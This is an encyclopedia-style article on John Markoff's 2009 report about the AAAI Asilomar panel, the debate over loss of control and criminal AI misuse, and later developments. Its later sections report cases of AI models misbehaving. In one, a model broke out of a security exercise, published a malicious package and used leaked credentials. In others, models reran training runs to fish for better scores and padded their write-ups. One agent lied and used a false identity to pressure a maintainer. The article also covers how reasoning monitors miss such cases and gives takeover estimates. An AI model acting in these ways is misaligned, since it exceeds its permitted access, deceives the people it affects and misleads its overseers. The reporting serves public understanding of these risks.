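# John Markoff's 2009 New York Times report on the AAAI Asilomar panel and the future of AI

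## The panel, the Asilomar meeting and the newspaper article

On 25 July 2009 the New York Times published "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", an article by John Markoff, the paper's Silicon Valley reporter. It reported on a private meeting of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers that February at Asilomar, a conference centre on Monterey Bay in California. The meeting was part of a year-long study, the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the oldest scientific society in the field, had commissioned the panel to consider where AI research might lead and how it might affect society. Markoff's article came out before the panel had released any written findings. The panel's chairs published a summary in August that was much more reassuring than the article's headline.

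### The panel and its brief

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, convened the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Other members included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. Grosz and Stone (2018) later wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz had in mind "a largely field-internal reflection". The brief was still broad, covering when AI might match or pass human abilities, whether people could lose control of intelligent machines, what the social and legal effects would be, and whether researchers should have guidelines for their own work.

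The brief named two older ideas behind the question of control. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (JGF, 2009) reprinted the passage on the day of Markoff's article. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when people create smarter-than-human machines and change becomes too fast to foresee what follows. By 2009 the singularity's best-known champion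 was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected it to bring much longer lives and great wealth.

The panel split into three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", Milind Tambe the one on potentially disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz the one on ethical and legal challenges. The August interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), left "Guidelines" out of the title of McAllester's group and called Tambe's "Shorter-Term Challenges". These changes may only be editorial, but the report also contains no guidelines for research and no dates for human-level AI, though the panel's brief had raised both.

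The panel's discussions began by phone in mid-2008, according to *Smart machines* by the New Scientist reporter Campbell (2009). The panel then met at Asilomar, but the sources disagree on the date. Markoff apparently gave it as 25 February, based on a summary of his article by the Italian foundation Fondazione Bassetti (2009). AAAI's caption to a group photograph of 19 members gives 21 and 22 February. AAAI's dates are almost certainly right, because Campbell wrote that the members met for a weekend, and in 2009 the 21st was a Saturday and the 25th a Wednesday.

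On 15 July the chairs and six members presented highlights in a one-hour session at IJCAI, a large AI conference in Pasadena. The conference's notice, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Tambe and Waltz among the speakers but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with loss of control. Markoff's article appeared ten days later, and the interim report followed in August.

### How Markoff built the article

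Markoff opened by reporting that computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI were debating whether to limit research that could cause people to lose control of the systems they rely on for tasks "from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone". A reader called Strudelkugel posted this opening to the technology forum Slashdot as *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, and it drew hundreds of comments. Markoff put the reassurance later in the article. *Experts Fear Robots Will Outsmart Humans* (Colgrass, 2009), a same-day digest for the news site Newser, kept this order, giving the fears first, then the researchers' view that runaway superintelligence was unlikely, and then more immediate dangers, such as criminals with speech synthesis and machines that kill on their own.

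It is unclear how fair the article's opening was. A debate about limits on research would have been within the panel's brief, and Colgrass inferred from the article that the final report might recommend doing some research under tight security. But in August Horvitz and Selman asked for more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, on privacy and on security, and proposed no such restrictions. Either the discussion of limits at Asilomar produced little, or the chairs chose not to report it.

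Markoff listed lost work among the nearer dangers, with the self-driving car as an example, and Fondazione Bassetti came away with the impression that robots introduced on a mass scale might "change the face of society forever". In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote about malicious software, legal liability and machines that feign emotion, but they did not mention employment, which would probably have mattered most to the newspaper's readers.

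After describing the nearer dangers, Markoff turned to Good and Vinge. He contrasted William Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who found their vision plausible and unnerving, with Kurzweil, who welcomed it. JGF guessed that this history came from Wikipedia, but Markoff replied in the comments that it came from an interview with Horvitz.

Horvitz raised it because he believed computer scientists had to answer such ideas. He told Markoff that something had changed in the past five to eight years and that "Technologists are replacing religion". He said their ideas in some ways recalled the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven at the end of days. The Catholic magazine Commonweal picked out this remark. It fits poorly under a headline about scientists worrying that machines may outsmart man, because Horvitz was talking about what people had come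 to believe about machines.

Mitchell was the only person in the article who described changing his mind. He had gone to Asilomar "very optimistic about the future of A.I." and convinced that Joy and Kurzweil were both far off in their predictions. The meeting, he said, "made me want to be more outspoken about these issues", particularly the vast amounts of data that others collect about people's private lives. He did not say that he now thought Joy or Kurzweil was right.

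The article ended on a hopeful note. Horvitz had built a voice system that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that. A physician told Horvitz afterwards that this was a great idea and added, "I have no time for that."

### The comparison with 1975

In 1975, more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers had met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for making genetic sequences that do not occur in nature. Guidelines for the research followed, and people still cite the meeting as the model of scientists restraining themselves. Markoff compared the two meetings and quoted Paul Berg, who had organised the one in 1975. Berg advised talking to the public early. He warned that "if you wait too long and the sides become entrenched", as had happened with genetically modified food,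 people talk past each other.

Horvitz and Selman accepted the parallel with the biologists' meeting up to a point. They wanted the panel to show the same sense of social responsibility and hoped its final report would be as crisp and readable as the biologists'. But they admitted they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and said "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced an emergency. The power to modify genes was recent, the work was moving fast, and a moratorium had only just interrupted it. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs cited *The Singularity Is Near*, the title of a book and a forthcoming film, as an example.

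Campbell instead contrasted genetically modified crops, which did not exist in 1975, with AI, which in 2009 was already vacuuming floors, helping lifeguards spot drowning swimmers and choosing routes for drivers. This fits poorly with the chairs' argument, since a technology in daily use might seem to need attention sooner than one still in the laboratory. The chairs partly conceded this when they noted that real-world applications were arriving faster and that AI methods were spreading to developers outside research.

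Their main reason did not last long. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had felt "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Selman still thought the 1975 precedent hard to follow, but now because a general technique such as face recognition is hard to restrict once it exists, whereas biologists could physically contain an experiment or ban it.

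### Reception

The article ran on the front page of the Sunday paper on 26 July, and many people in computing disliked it. Fortnow (2009), a computer scientist who knew several of the panellists, complained in his blog post *The Singularity* that it "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". In the same post, however, he described a conversation with McAllester, the chair of the subgroup on control, who took such ideas seriously. McAllester expected two milestones, first computers that people can easily converse with and then a computer that improves itself repeatedly. He would not commit to a date for the singularity, but said that it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. Fortnow did not take the idea seriously, because he believed that people think in ways no computer can.

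Others objected that AI had made too little progress to be frightening. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* quoted the investor Chris Dixon as saying, "AI researchers I know are embarrassed by the lack of progress". The chairs had made much the same point more politely with the phrase "somewhat disappointing". In a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, *How would it be, for example, to relate to a machine* (2009), a commenter who worked in robotics wrote, "I'm not scared of a damn thing I've ever worked on", but added that people should be thinking about the ethics and that it was not yet time to panic. Jason Fleischer, a robotics researcher, expressed nearly the same view in an interview with the Voice of San Diego (2009). He also believed that Kurzweil had helped to organise the meeting, though Kurzweil was not a member of the panel.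 The mistake suggests how closely readers of the article had come to associate the panel with the ideas it doubted.

JGF had the opposite reaction. He gathered from the article that the meeting had dealt with near-term matters, and he thought it did not sound "terribly interesting". Two weeks later he read AAAI's own description of the panel's brief, found it more ambitious than Markoff had made it seem, and said he was impressed.

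Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, made the more specific criticism that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended the meeting. They had an interest in the matter, having just published a book on how to build artificial moral agents. Campbell, however, had described the panel as including "ethical and legal scholars". The interim report supports Wallach and Allen. In it, Horvitz and Selman called the panellists leading AI researchers and said it would be valuable to engage ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars in future.

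Early in August John Arlidge retold the story in more alarming terms for the British site Times Online, under the headline "Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots". He wrote that the researchers were privately so worried that they had held a "secret meeting" to discuss limiting their work. The meeting had been private but not secret, since the chairs had presented its results in a conference ballroom three weeks earlier.

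Campbell's New Scientist article of 27 July drew on the same presentation. He too opened with invading machines, but he soon moved on to what AI could do at the time, and he quoted the panellist Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University as saying, "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries". He was most alarmed by malicious software on smartphones, and he ended by reporting that the internet was not about to become self-aware. Campbell and Markoff hardly differ on the facts, and both reported that the panel doubted a runaway intelligence explosion, but a hurried reader would have met different points first in each article.

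Neither chair seems to have resented Markoff for the headline. AAAI still links to the article from the panel's page, and Horvitz's website, in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists it next to Campbell's.

### What came of the panel

Readers of the article expected a full report before the end of 2009. It seems never to have appeared. A 2012 book of essays on the singularity reprinted Horvitz and Selman's interim report, still with the statement that the final report "has not yet been issued". That statement may have been out of date by then, but a 2026 version of AAAI's page offers only the chairs' August summary and the slides from Pasadena.

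*The Singularity Hypothesis* printed the report in a part called "Skepticism", with two replies. Vinge's reply was friendly. He agreed with the panel about the value of better collaboration between people and machines, and remarked that talk of the singularity is only partly about avoiding disaster. The AI researcher Itamar Arel was harsher. He thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at its slow progress, but that a breakthrough might be close. He mentioned deep learning, then still a niche, among the promising lines of work.

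The panel also led to a longer-lasting study, known as AI100. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that many of the panel's questions "would not be easy to address in a single setting". He wanted a programme that would return to them for a century and build up an archive. He took the proposal to Stanford University early in 2014, the university accepted it in June, and the study began that December. A standing committee recruits a new panel of experts about every five years. Horvitz's topics for them included criminal AI, warfare, loss of control and, this time, the effect of automation on work.

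Members of the 2009 panel have led much of AI100's work. Grosz was the first chair of its standing committee and Stone led its first study panel, though neither appears in the Asilomar photograph. Sheila McIlraith, who is in the photograph, now chairs the committee, according to AI100.

Stone's panel of 17 published the first report in September 2016, on how AI might change life in North American cities by 2030. The panel judged that in the near term AI would more likely replace tasks than whole jobs, and that people find it easier to see which jobs will disappear than to imagine new ones. By 2026 self-driving vehicles, Markoff's example, had reached "mass-scale deployment", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (2026) reported from the same index that employment of younger workers in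 fields exposed to AI is already falling. This first sign of lost work could have other causes, but neither the 2009 panel nor the 2016 panel had even this much evidence.

In 2018, Grosz and Stone wrote that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". A panel chaired by the computer scientist Mike Wooldridge published the third AI100 report in November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and that even five years earlier few people had foreseen where AI would be.

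## Loss of control: the worry in the headline and the panel's doubts

Early in his article, Markoff reported that researchers were debating limits on work that might lead to loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they had built. In August, Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was "overall skeptical" of the radical views of futurists and science-fiction authors. They said this skepticism extended to an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

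Both accounts could be accurate, since people can debate a danger for months and then decide it is unlikely. The panel doubted that there would be a "large-scale" loss of control, but it took smaller failures seriously. Its legal subgroup discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw.

### The panel's reasons

Horvitz and Selman's interim report records the panel's scepticism but gives surprisingly little argument for it, so the reasons have to come from other parts of the report and from Campbell's account of the Pasadena session.

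One reason was that progress had been disappointingly slow, as the chairs had admitted. In 2009 researchers were still struggling to teach machines to tell everyday objects apart, so they had reason to doubt forecasts of sudden success.

A better reason for doubt was that no existing project could lead to a system capable of improving itself. Campbell reported that most members therefore doubted a runaway chain of self-improving machines would occur in the foreseeable future, though the panel accepted it as a theoretical possibility. Dietterich pointed out that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", systems good at one narrow thing such as mathematics. Good's argument depends on a machine skilled at designing machines, and a program that finds driving routes does not gain that skill by finding better routes.

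The panel also thought that talk of the far future did harm by drawing attention away from nearer problems. McAllester's subgroup noticed that the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the difficulties of systems already coming into use. This concern had some merit, because a researcher in 2009 could do useful work on privacy or malicious software but much less about a superintelligence whose design nobody could sketch.

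Even so, Horvitz and Selman reported that panel members saw value in more research on how to predict and check what complex computer systems will do, so that fewer of them surprise the people who use them. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a description of the forms it might take. Horvitz, the panel's chair, went further when he spoke to Campbell, warning that researchers were close to creating systems too complex and opaque for them to understand.

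### Disagreement inside the panel

The panellists agreed unanimously that human-level AI is possible in principle, according to Campbell, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000. At least one member therefore thought it could arrive within the working life of a graduate student.

McAllester was near the early end of the range. According to Fortnow's post *The Singularity*, McAllester thought people would notice the first milestone, easy conversation with computers, when automated help systems became helpful. He thought computers would have to reach the second milestone, the "AI Chain Reaction" of repeated self-improvement, before they could do everything people can.

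McAllester was in an odd position, because he chaired the subgroup that gave the interim report's most reassuring advice. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". Someone later asked him by email whether there had been any progress in sharing those reasons. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he himself thought a chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed" and that he was trying his "very hardest to make it happen".

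Horvitz also didn't take a clear side. He told an interviewer that expecting one of his virtual receptionists to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. When asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no and that he had "mixed feelings".

The published argument did not justify the advice about outreach. Slow progress and the lack of self-improving projects are evidence that an intelligence explosion was not close in 2009. They have little bearing on what would happen once somebody built a machine that could do AI research, which the panel agreed was possible. Horvitz and Selman also wrote that technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely an intelligence explosion was. If that work was still needed, the panel had no good basis for telling the public that the likelihood was low. It could fairly have said that,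 as far as most members could tell, an intelligence explosion would not happen soon.

The best defence of the advice is that exaggerated fear can also do harm. In 2015 slides for Horvitz's AI100 study, Grosz asked whether anxiety about losing control of machines might slow down useful applications or shut down important research. That worry is reasonable and supports communicating carefully, but it isn't evidence of how likely loss of control is.

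### Objections to the reassurance

Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, quoted the outreach advice and objected to it. He expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born. He reasoned that neuroscience shows that the mind has a physical basis, and that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible.

He partly agreed with the panel about control. He wrote that people "may not have to fear humans losing control of machines", because the machines would serve their owners. He feared the owners instead. Obedient machines could put masses of people out of work and supply dictators with robot armies, and if the rich could buy intelligence and use it to earn more wealth, nobody born poor could ever catch up. This is a real gap in the interim report, which treats bad outcomes mainly as accidents or crimes, but it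 is a different objection from the one in the newspaper's headline.

Arel's 2012 reply to Horvitz and Selman is closer to the worry in the headline. Arel wanted researchers to start by assuming that human-level machines were plausible. He asked how long people would have before they could no longer control the development of "this new life form on earth", and whether anyone could keep the technology from adversaries. He admitted that nobody could yet answer such questions, but warned that dismissing them might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The charge is partly unfair, because the panel had not dismissed human-level AI, but the panel had barely addressed his questions about what comes afterwards.

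Vinge was much milder. He thought the most important way to secure a good outcome was better collaboration between people and machines, along with continued discussion. He thought no one needed to "cry in the wilderness", since more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. He also agreed that explicit AI research was only part of a very large undertaking, with demand for better computing and automation coming from almost every direction. If so, the absence of self-improvement projects in AI laboratories was less reassuring than it seemed, which weakens the panel's case.

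The harshest judgement came in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), which described "AI Risk Deniers" as people who reject any concern about AI risk, even from systems in use or about to be, and gave the panel as an example. The description does not fit the panel, which asked for research on malicious software, privacy and unexpected behaviour, all risks from systems in use or soon to be. Yampolskiy quoted the interim report's sceptical passage at length but stopped just before the sentence beginning "Nevertheless", in which Horvitz and Selman call for work on verification.

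His own definitions also weaken his argument. He defined denial as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, but the open letters and industry coalitions he cited as signs of a consensus appeared years after the panel. A few paragraphs later he wrote that "skepticism" is a reasonable label for doubts about future superintelligent systems, since nobody can yet test them. The panel's doubts were of this kind, and Horvitz and Selman had used the same word for them.

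Yampolskiy had a better argument against the view that superintelligence is too far off to work on. Safety methods might take even longer to develop than the machines, so a long wait for superintelligence is no reason to delay work on safety. He also suspected AI researchers of a conflict of interest, since their funding and careers depend on AI research being allowed to continue. That may have influenced the panel's mood, but McAllester doesn't fit the explanation well, because he was working as hard as he could to cause a chain reaction and still took the possibility more seriously than the report did.

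### How opinion changed

In slides from about 2015, Selman explains why many researchers had become less relaxed. For decades the field had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing did. Even Stanley, Sebastian Thrun's robot car of 2005, drove "blind", in Selman's word. When machines began to recognise what their cameras and microphones picked up, researchers could suddenly connect the older methods to real surroundings.

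The cause was deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman conceded that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. This undermines the panel's argument from slow progress, because part of the delay had been a wait for hardware, which was improving regardless of whether AI researchers had new ideas.

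Grosz's slides list deep learning among the panel's findings, as an example of a technical surprise that might bring a jump in capabilities. The interim report doesn't mention it. The panel may have discussed it and the chairs left it out, but it seems at least as likely that Grosz added the example later.

In 2015, Selman still saw large gaps in AI's abilities, such as common sense. He gave the example of a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". To understand it, a machine has to work out which object "it" refers to. He also thought researchers were more likely to agree on safeguards than on bans. One idea was to prove mathematically that a system would stay within certain limits. Another was to have separate AI modules "watch" a system as it ran.

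### Machines that do AI research

By 2026 the panel's second reason no longer held either. Leading companies openly say they are building automated AI researchers. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague instruction. (Post-training turns a model that has learned from a mass of text into a useful assistant.) In June Anthropic put the human share of decisions about research direction at under 10% for the routine work between major breakthroughs. It said that full self-improvement, in which a system designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

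The best evidence that it had not happened comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent something comparable to a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

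Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups then made the results look better than they were. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still did not fully match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

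Owen and Bye concluded that AI was "far from automating AI R&D". This is good evidence against the claim that an intelligence explosion had already begun. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because the test covered a single discovery and they also called progress "exceptionally fast". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR in November, reached a similar view of the pace and added that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure.

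### What researchers now expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion for them as a process in which AI develops more advanced AI, each round faster and better than the last, until the process sustains itself without people. Some panellists had wanted this kind of definition in 2009.

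Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Their views are far from the panel's "overall skepticism" in 2009, but doubts about speed remained common. Sixteen interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and in 11 the researcher mentioned computing power as a limit. Many also expected machines to be worse at choosing good ideas than at carrying them out.

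The 182 people invited were not a random sample. Many were found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through personal contacts. People who think the subject is silly had less reason to accept, so the numbers are a poor guide to the whole field. The split within the group is more informative. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One professor described scepticism as "a cultural thing in academia", and another participant said that academics who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked a reputation as a crackpot. A researcher who had left one of the companies said, in effect, that people inside them had watched the sceptics' arguments fail every couple of years. Both groups have incentives, academics to protect their reputations and companies to convince investors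 that progress is rapid.

Forecasts had shortened further by late 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil said they differed mainly over how likely they thought a "software-only singularity" was. In this scenario the supply of computing power stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems find ways to use it more efficiently, which produces still better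 systems. The loop might deliver ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thought this was more than 50% likely within about three years. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for such confidence and put the chance at 10–20%.

Erdil, the sceptic in this exchange, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, which is 31 years after the Asilomar meeting and close to the early end of the panel's range. A one-in-ten or one-in-five chance within three years is also too high to count as the "low likelihood" that the panel wanted scientists to tell the public about.

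### Control in practice

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

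Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found a disposable email service, registered an account with the public library that most Python software comes from, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

In July Anthropic had largely accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after re-running the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. Mythos 5 did not act much differently when there were clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this "biased reasoning", combined with recklessness in pursuit of a task. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos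 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

None of this was the large-scale loss of control that the panel had doubted. Anthropic found no attempt in these cases to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Still, nobody was steering the models at the time, and the company did not find one of the incidents, from January, until August. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Selman had hoped for AI modules that watch other AI systems. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning made the surroundings look simulated. On this point the panel's request for research on verifying complex systems looks better than its verdict on loss of control,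 and Anthropic still calls representative testing "an open research problem".

A separate British government test was more troubling because an AI agent deceived a person. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's account of it, given in Toronto that November. A Claude agent had posted malicious code to a software project, and when the human maintainer got in its way, it lied and used a false identity to pressure him. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, argued that such training rewards high scores rather than real helpfulness, and that models are learning to game it. The padded results in Epoch AI's test are a small example of this gaming.

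Christiano warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported that by takeover he meant AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gave his figure for the coming year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gave his higher estimate of a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows development, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The two figures are compatible, since a system might have that power without using it. Both are one expert's judgement, and no experiment so far comes near to testing them.

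Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen. He wanted the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Anthropic supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Markoff mentioned limits on research near the top of his article, but the chairs left them out of their report. People inside the leading companies now argue for such limits in public.

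The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objection was that a line precise enough to enforce, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger it is supposed to mark. Almost all favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Their proposals included mandatory reports on how far the companies have automated their own research.

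## Criminal misuse: the danger the panel itself took seriously

The panel doubted that machines would run out of control, but it readily believed that criminals would misuse them. The newspaper and the panel largely agreed on this worry. Markoff wrote that the researchers had paid particular attention to the possibility that criminals could exploit AI systems "as soon as they were developed", a line that *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* reprinted. He asked what a criminal could do with speech synthesis good enough to pass for a person, and with software that mines personal information from smartphones.

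In *How would it be, for example, to relate to a machine*, a commenter mocked the idea of AI that could "mine information" from phones. The commenter also doubted that any virus was unstoppable, saying that nearly every virus had an antidote.

### The virus on the phone

In the panel's main example, as Campbell reported it, identity thieves plant a virus on somebody's smartphone. The virus silently monitors the owner's text messages, email, voice, diary and bank details. It then uses what it has gathered to impersonate the owner, with little or no guidance from the thieves.

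Only the last step needs AI. Spyware could already copy messages and passwords in 2009, but a person had to read them and decide what to do next. The virus the panel described would do that work itself, so a gang could rob far more people than its members could study themselves.

Most of the researchers thought they could build such a virus. "If we could do it, they could," Mitchell told Campbell, meaning organised crime syndicates. This is a reasonable argument that the syndicates could build one, but it leaves open whether they would bother while simpler frauds paid well. Peter Szolovits, an AI researcher at MIT who was not on the panel, worried about the phones themselves and said he certainly hadn't verified all the code running on his own.

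Horvitz and Selman described the danger more generally in the interim report's account of Tambe's subgroup on shorter-term challenges, and did not mention cloned voices. They wrote that "people, organizations, and hostile governments" might turn advances in AI to malevolent purposes. Future malware might spend a long time learning about a particular person or organisation and then do something damaging, perhaps in secret. "To our knowledge, such efforts have not yet occurred," they added. The panel still thought it wise to invest in defensive research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The chairs named security, cryptography, intrusion detection and user modelling (building a picture of how someone behaves). They also wanted much more research on using AI to protect privacy.

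When Arlidge retold the story for Times Online that same month, he wrote as though the crimes had begun. He reported that AI viruses "are helping criminals to steal people's identities" and that criminals were working on others to copy a phone owner's voice. He probably read Campbell's article, because his description of the smartphone virus repeats one of its phrases word for word. But he wrote that the virus does impersonate its victim, when Campbell had written only that it "could". He also reported that many of the new viruses defied extermination, which one speaker had called "the cockroach stage". There is little reason to believe his claims about the crimes, since the chairs knew of no such misuse.

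In 2014 Horvitz called the danger "criminal AI" and described a more ambitious form of it. He imagined malware that follows a person across several devices and services, infers the person's location and intentions, and performs "experiments to hone its skills" before committing a stealthy crime such as a financial attack. He expected both governments and gangs to build it. In the same document he asked whether systems that sound human on the telephone should have to disclose that they are automated, but he listed that question under ethics rather than crime.

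### Cloned voices and other fraud

Markoff's worry about speech has come true. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reported one case in October 2026. The same month, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) described scammers who had impersonated a specific sheriff. Five seconds of recorded speech can be enough, according to *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000* (Saleem, 2026), so these frauds don't depend on a virus that listens for months.

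Losses as large as the one in Saleem's headline must be either unusual or seldom reported. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) put the year's losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller uses the cloned voice of a loved one in trouble, at a little over $5 million. That is only about eight times Saleem's figure for a single victim.

The FBI's report covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table shows selected types of crime.

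| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Losses in all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | $8,648.6m |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment) | 135 | $30.3m | $3,046.6m |
| Romance and other confidence fraud, including distress scams | 626 | $19.0m | $929.3m |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6m | $362.9m |
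| Malware | 42 | $1.2m | $19.4m |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | $32.3m |
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3m | $20,877m |

Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the AI-related losses. Swindlers use AI to keep up thousands of conversations at once and to fake videos in which celebrities or executives endorse a scheme. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but suffered 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) also reported that older Americans' losses grew as cloned voices and fake videos made scams more convincing.

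AI-related losses of $893 million were only about 4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because a victim fooled by a cloned voice has no reason to mention AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the figure a floor, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved. Even so, the largest source of losses in 2025 was cryptocurrency investment fraud, at $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes most of it to gangs in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour, which suggests that these gangs have not yet automated the work.

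Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that came closer. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters, all played by Claude, sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting after their free messages ran out. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to take video calls and ease suspicion. Some users told the characters about serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character.

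The dating apps had the independence the panel feared, since Claude kept thousands of conversations going without anyone writing its replies. But the characters were invented, so the studio didn't need to steal anyone's personal information.

### Malware that borrows its intelligence

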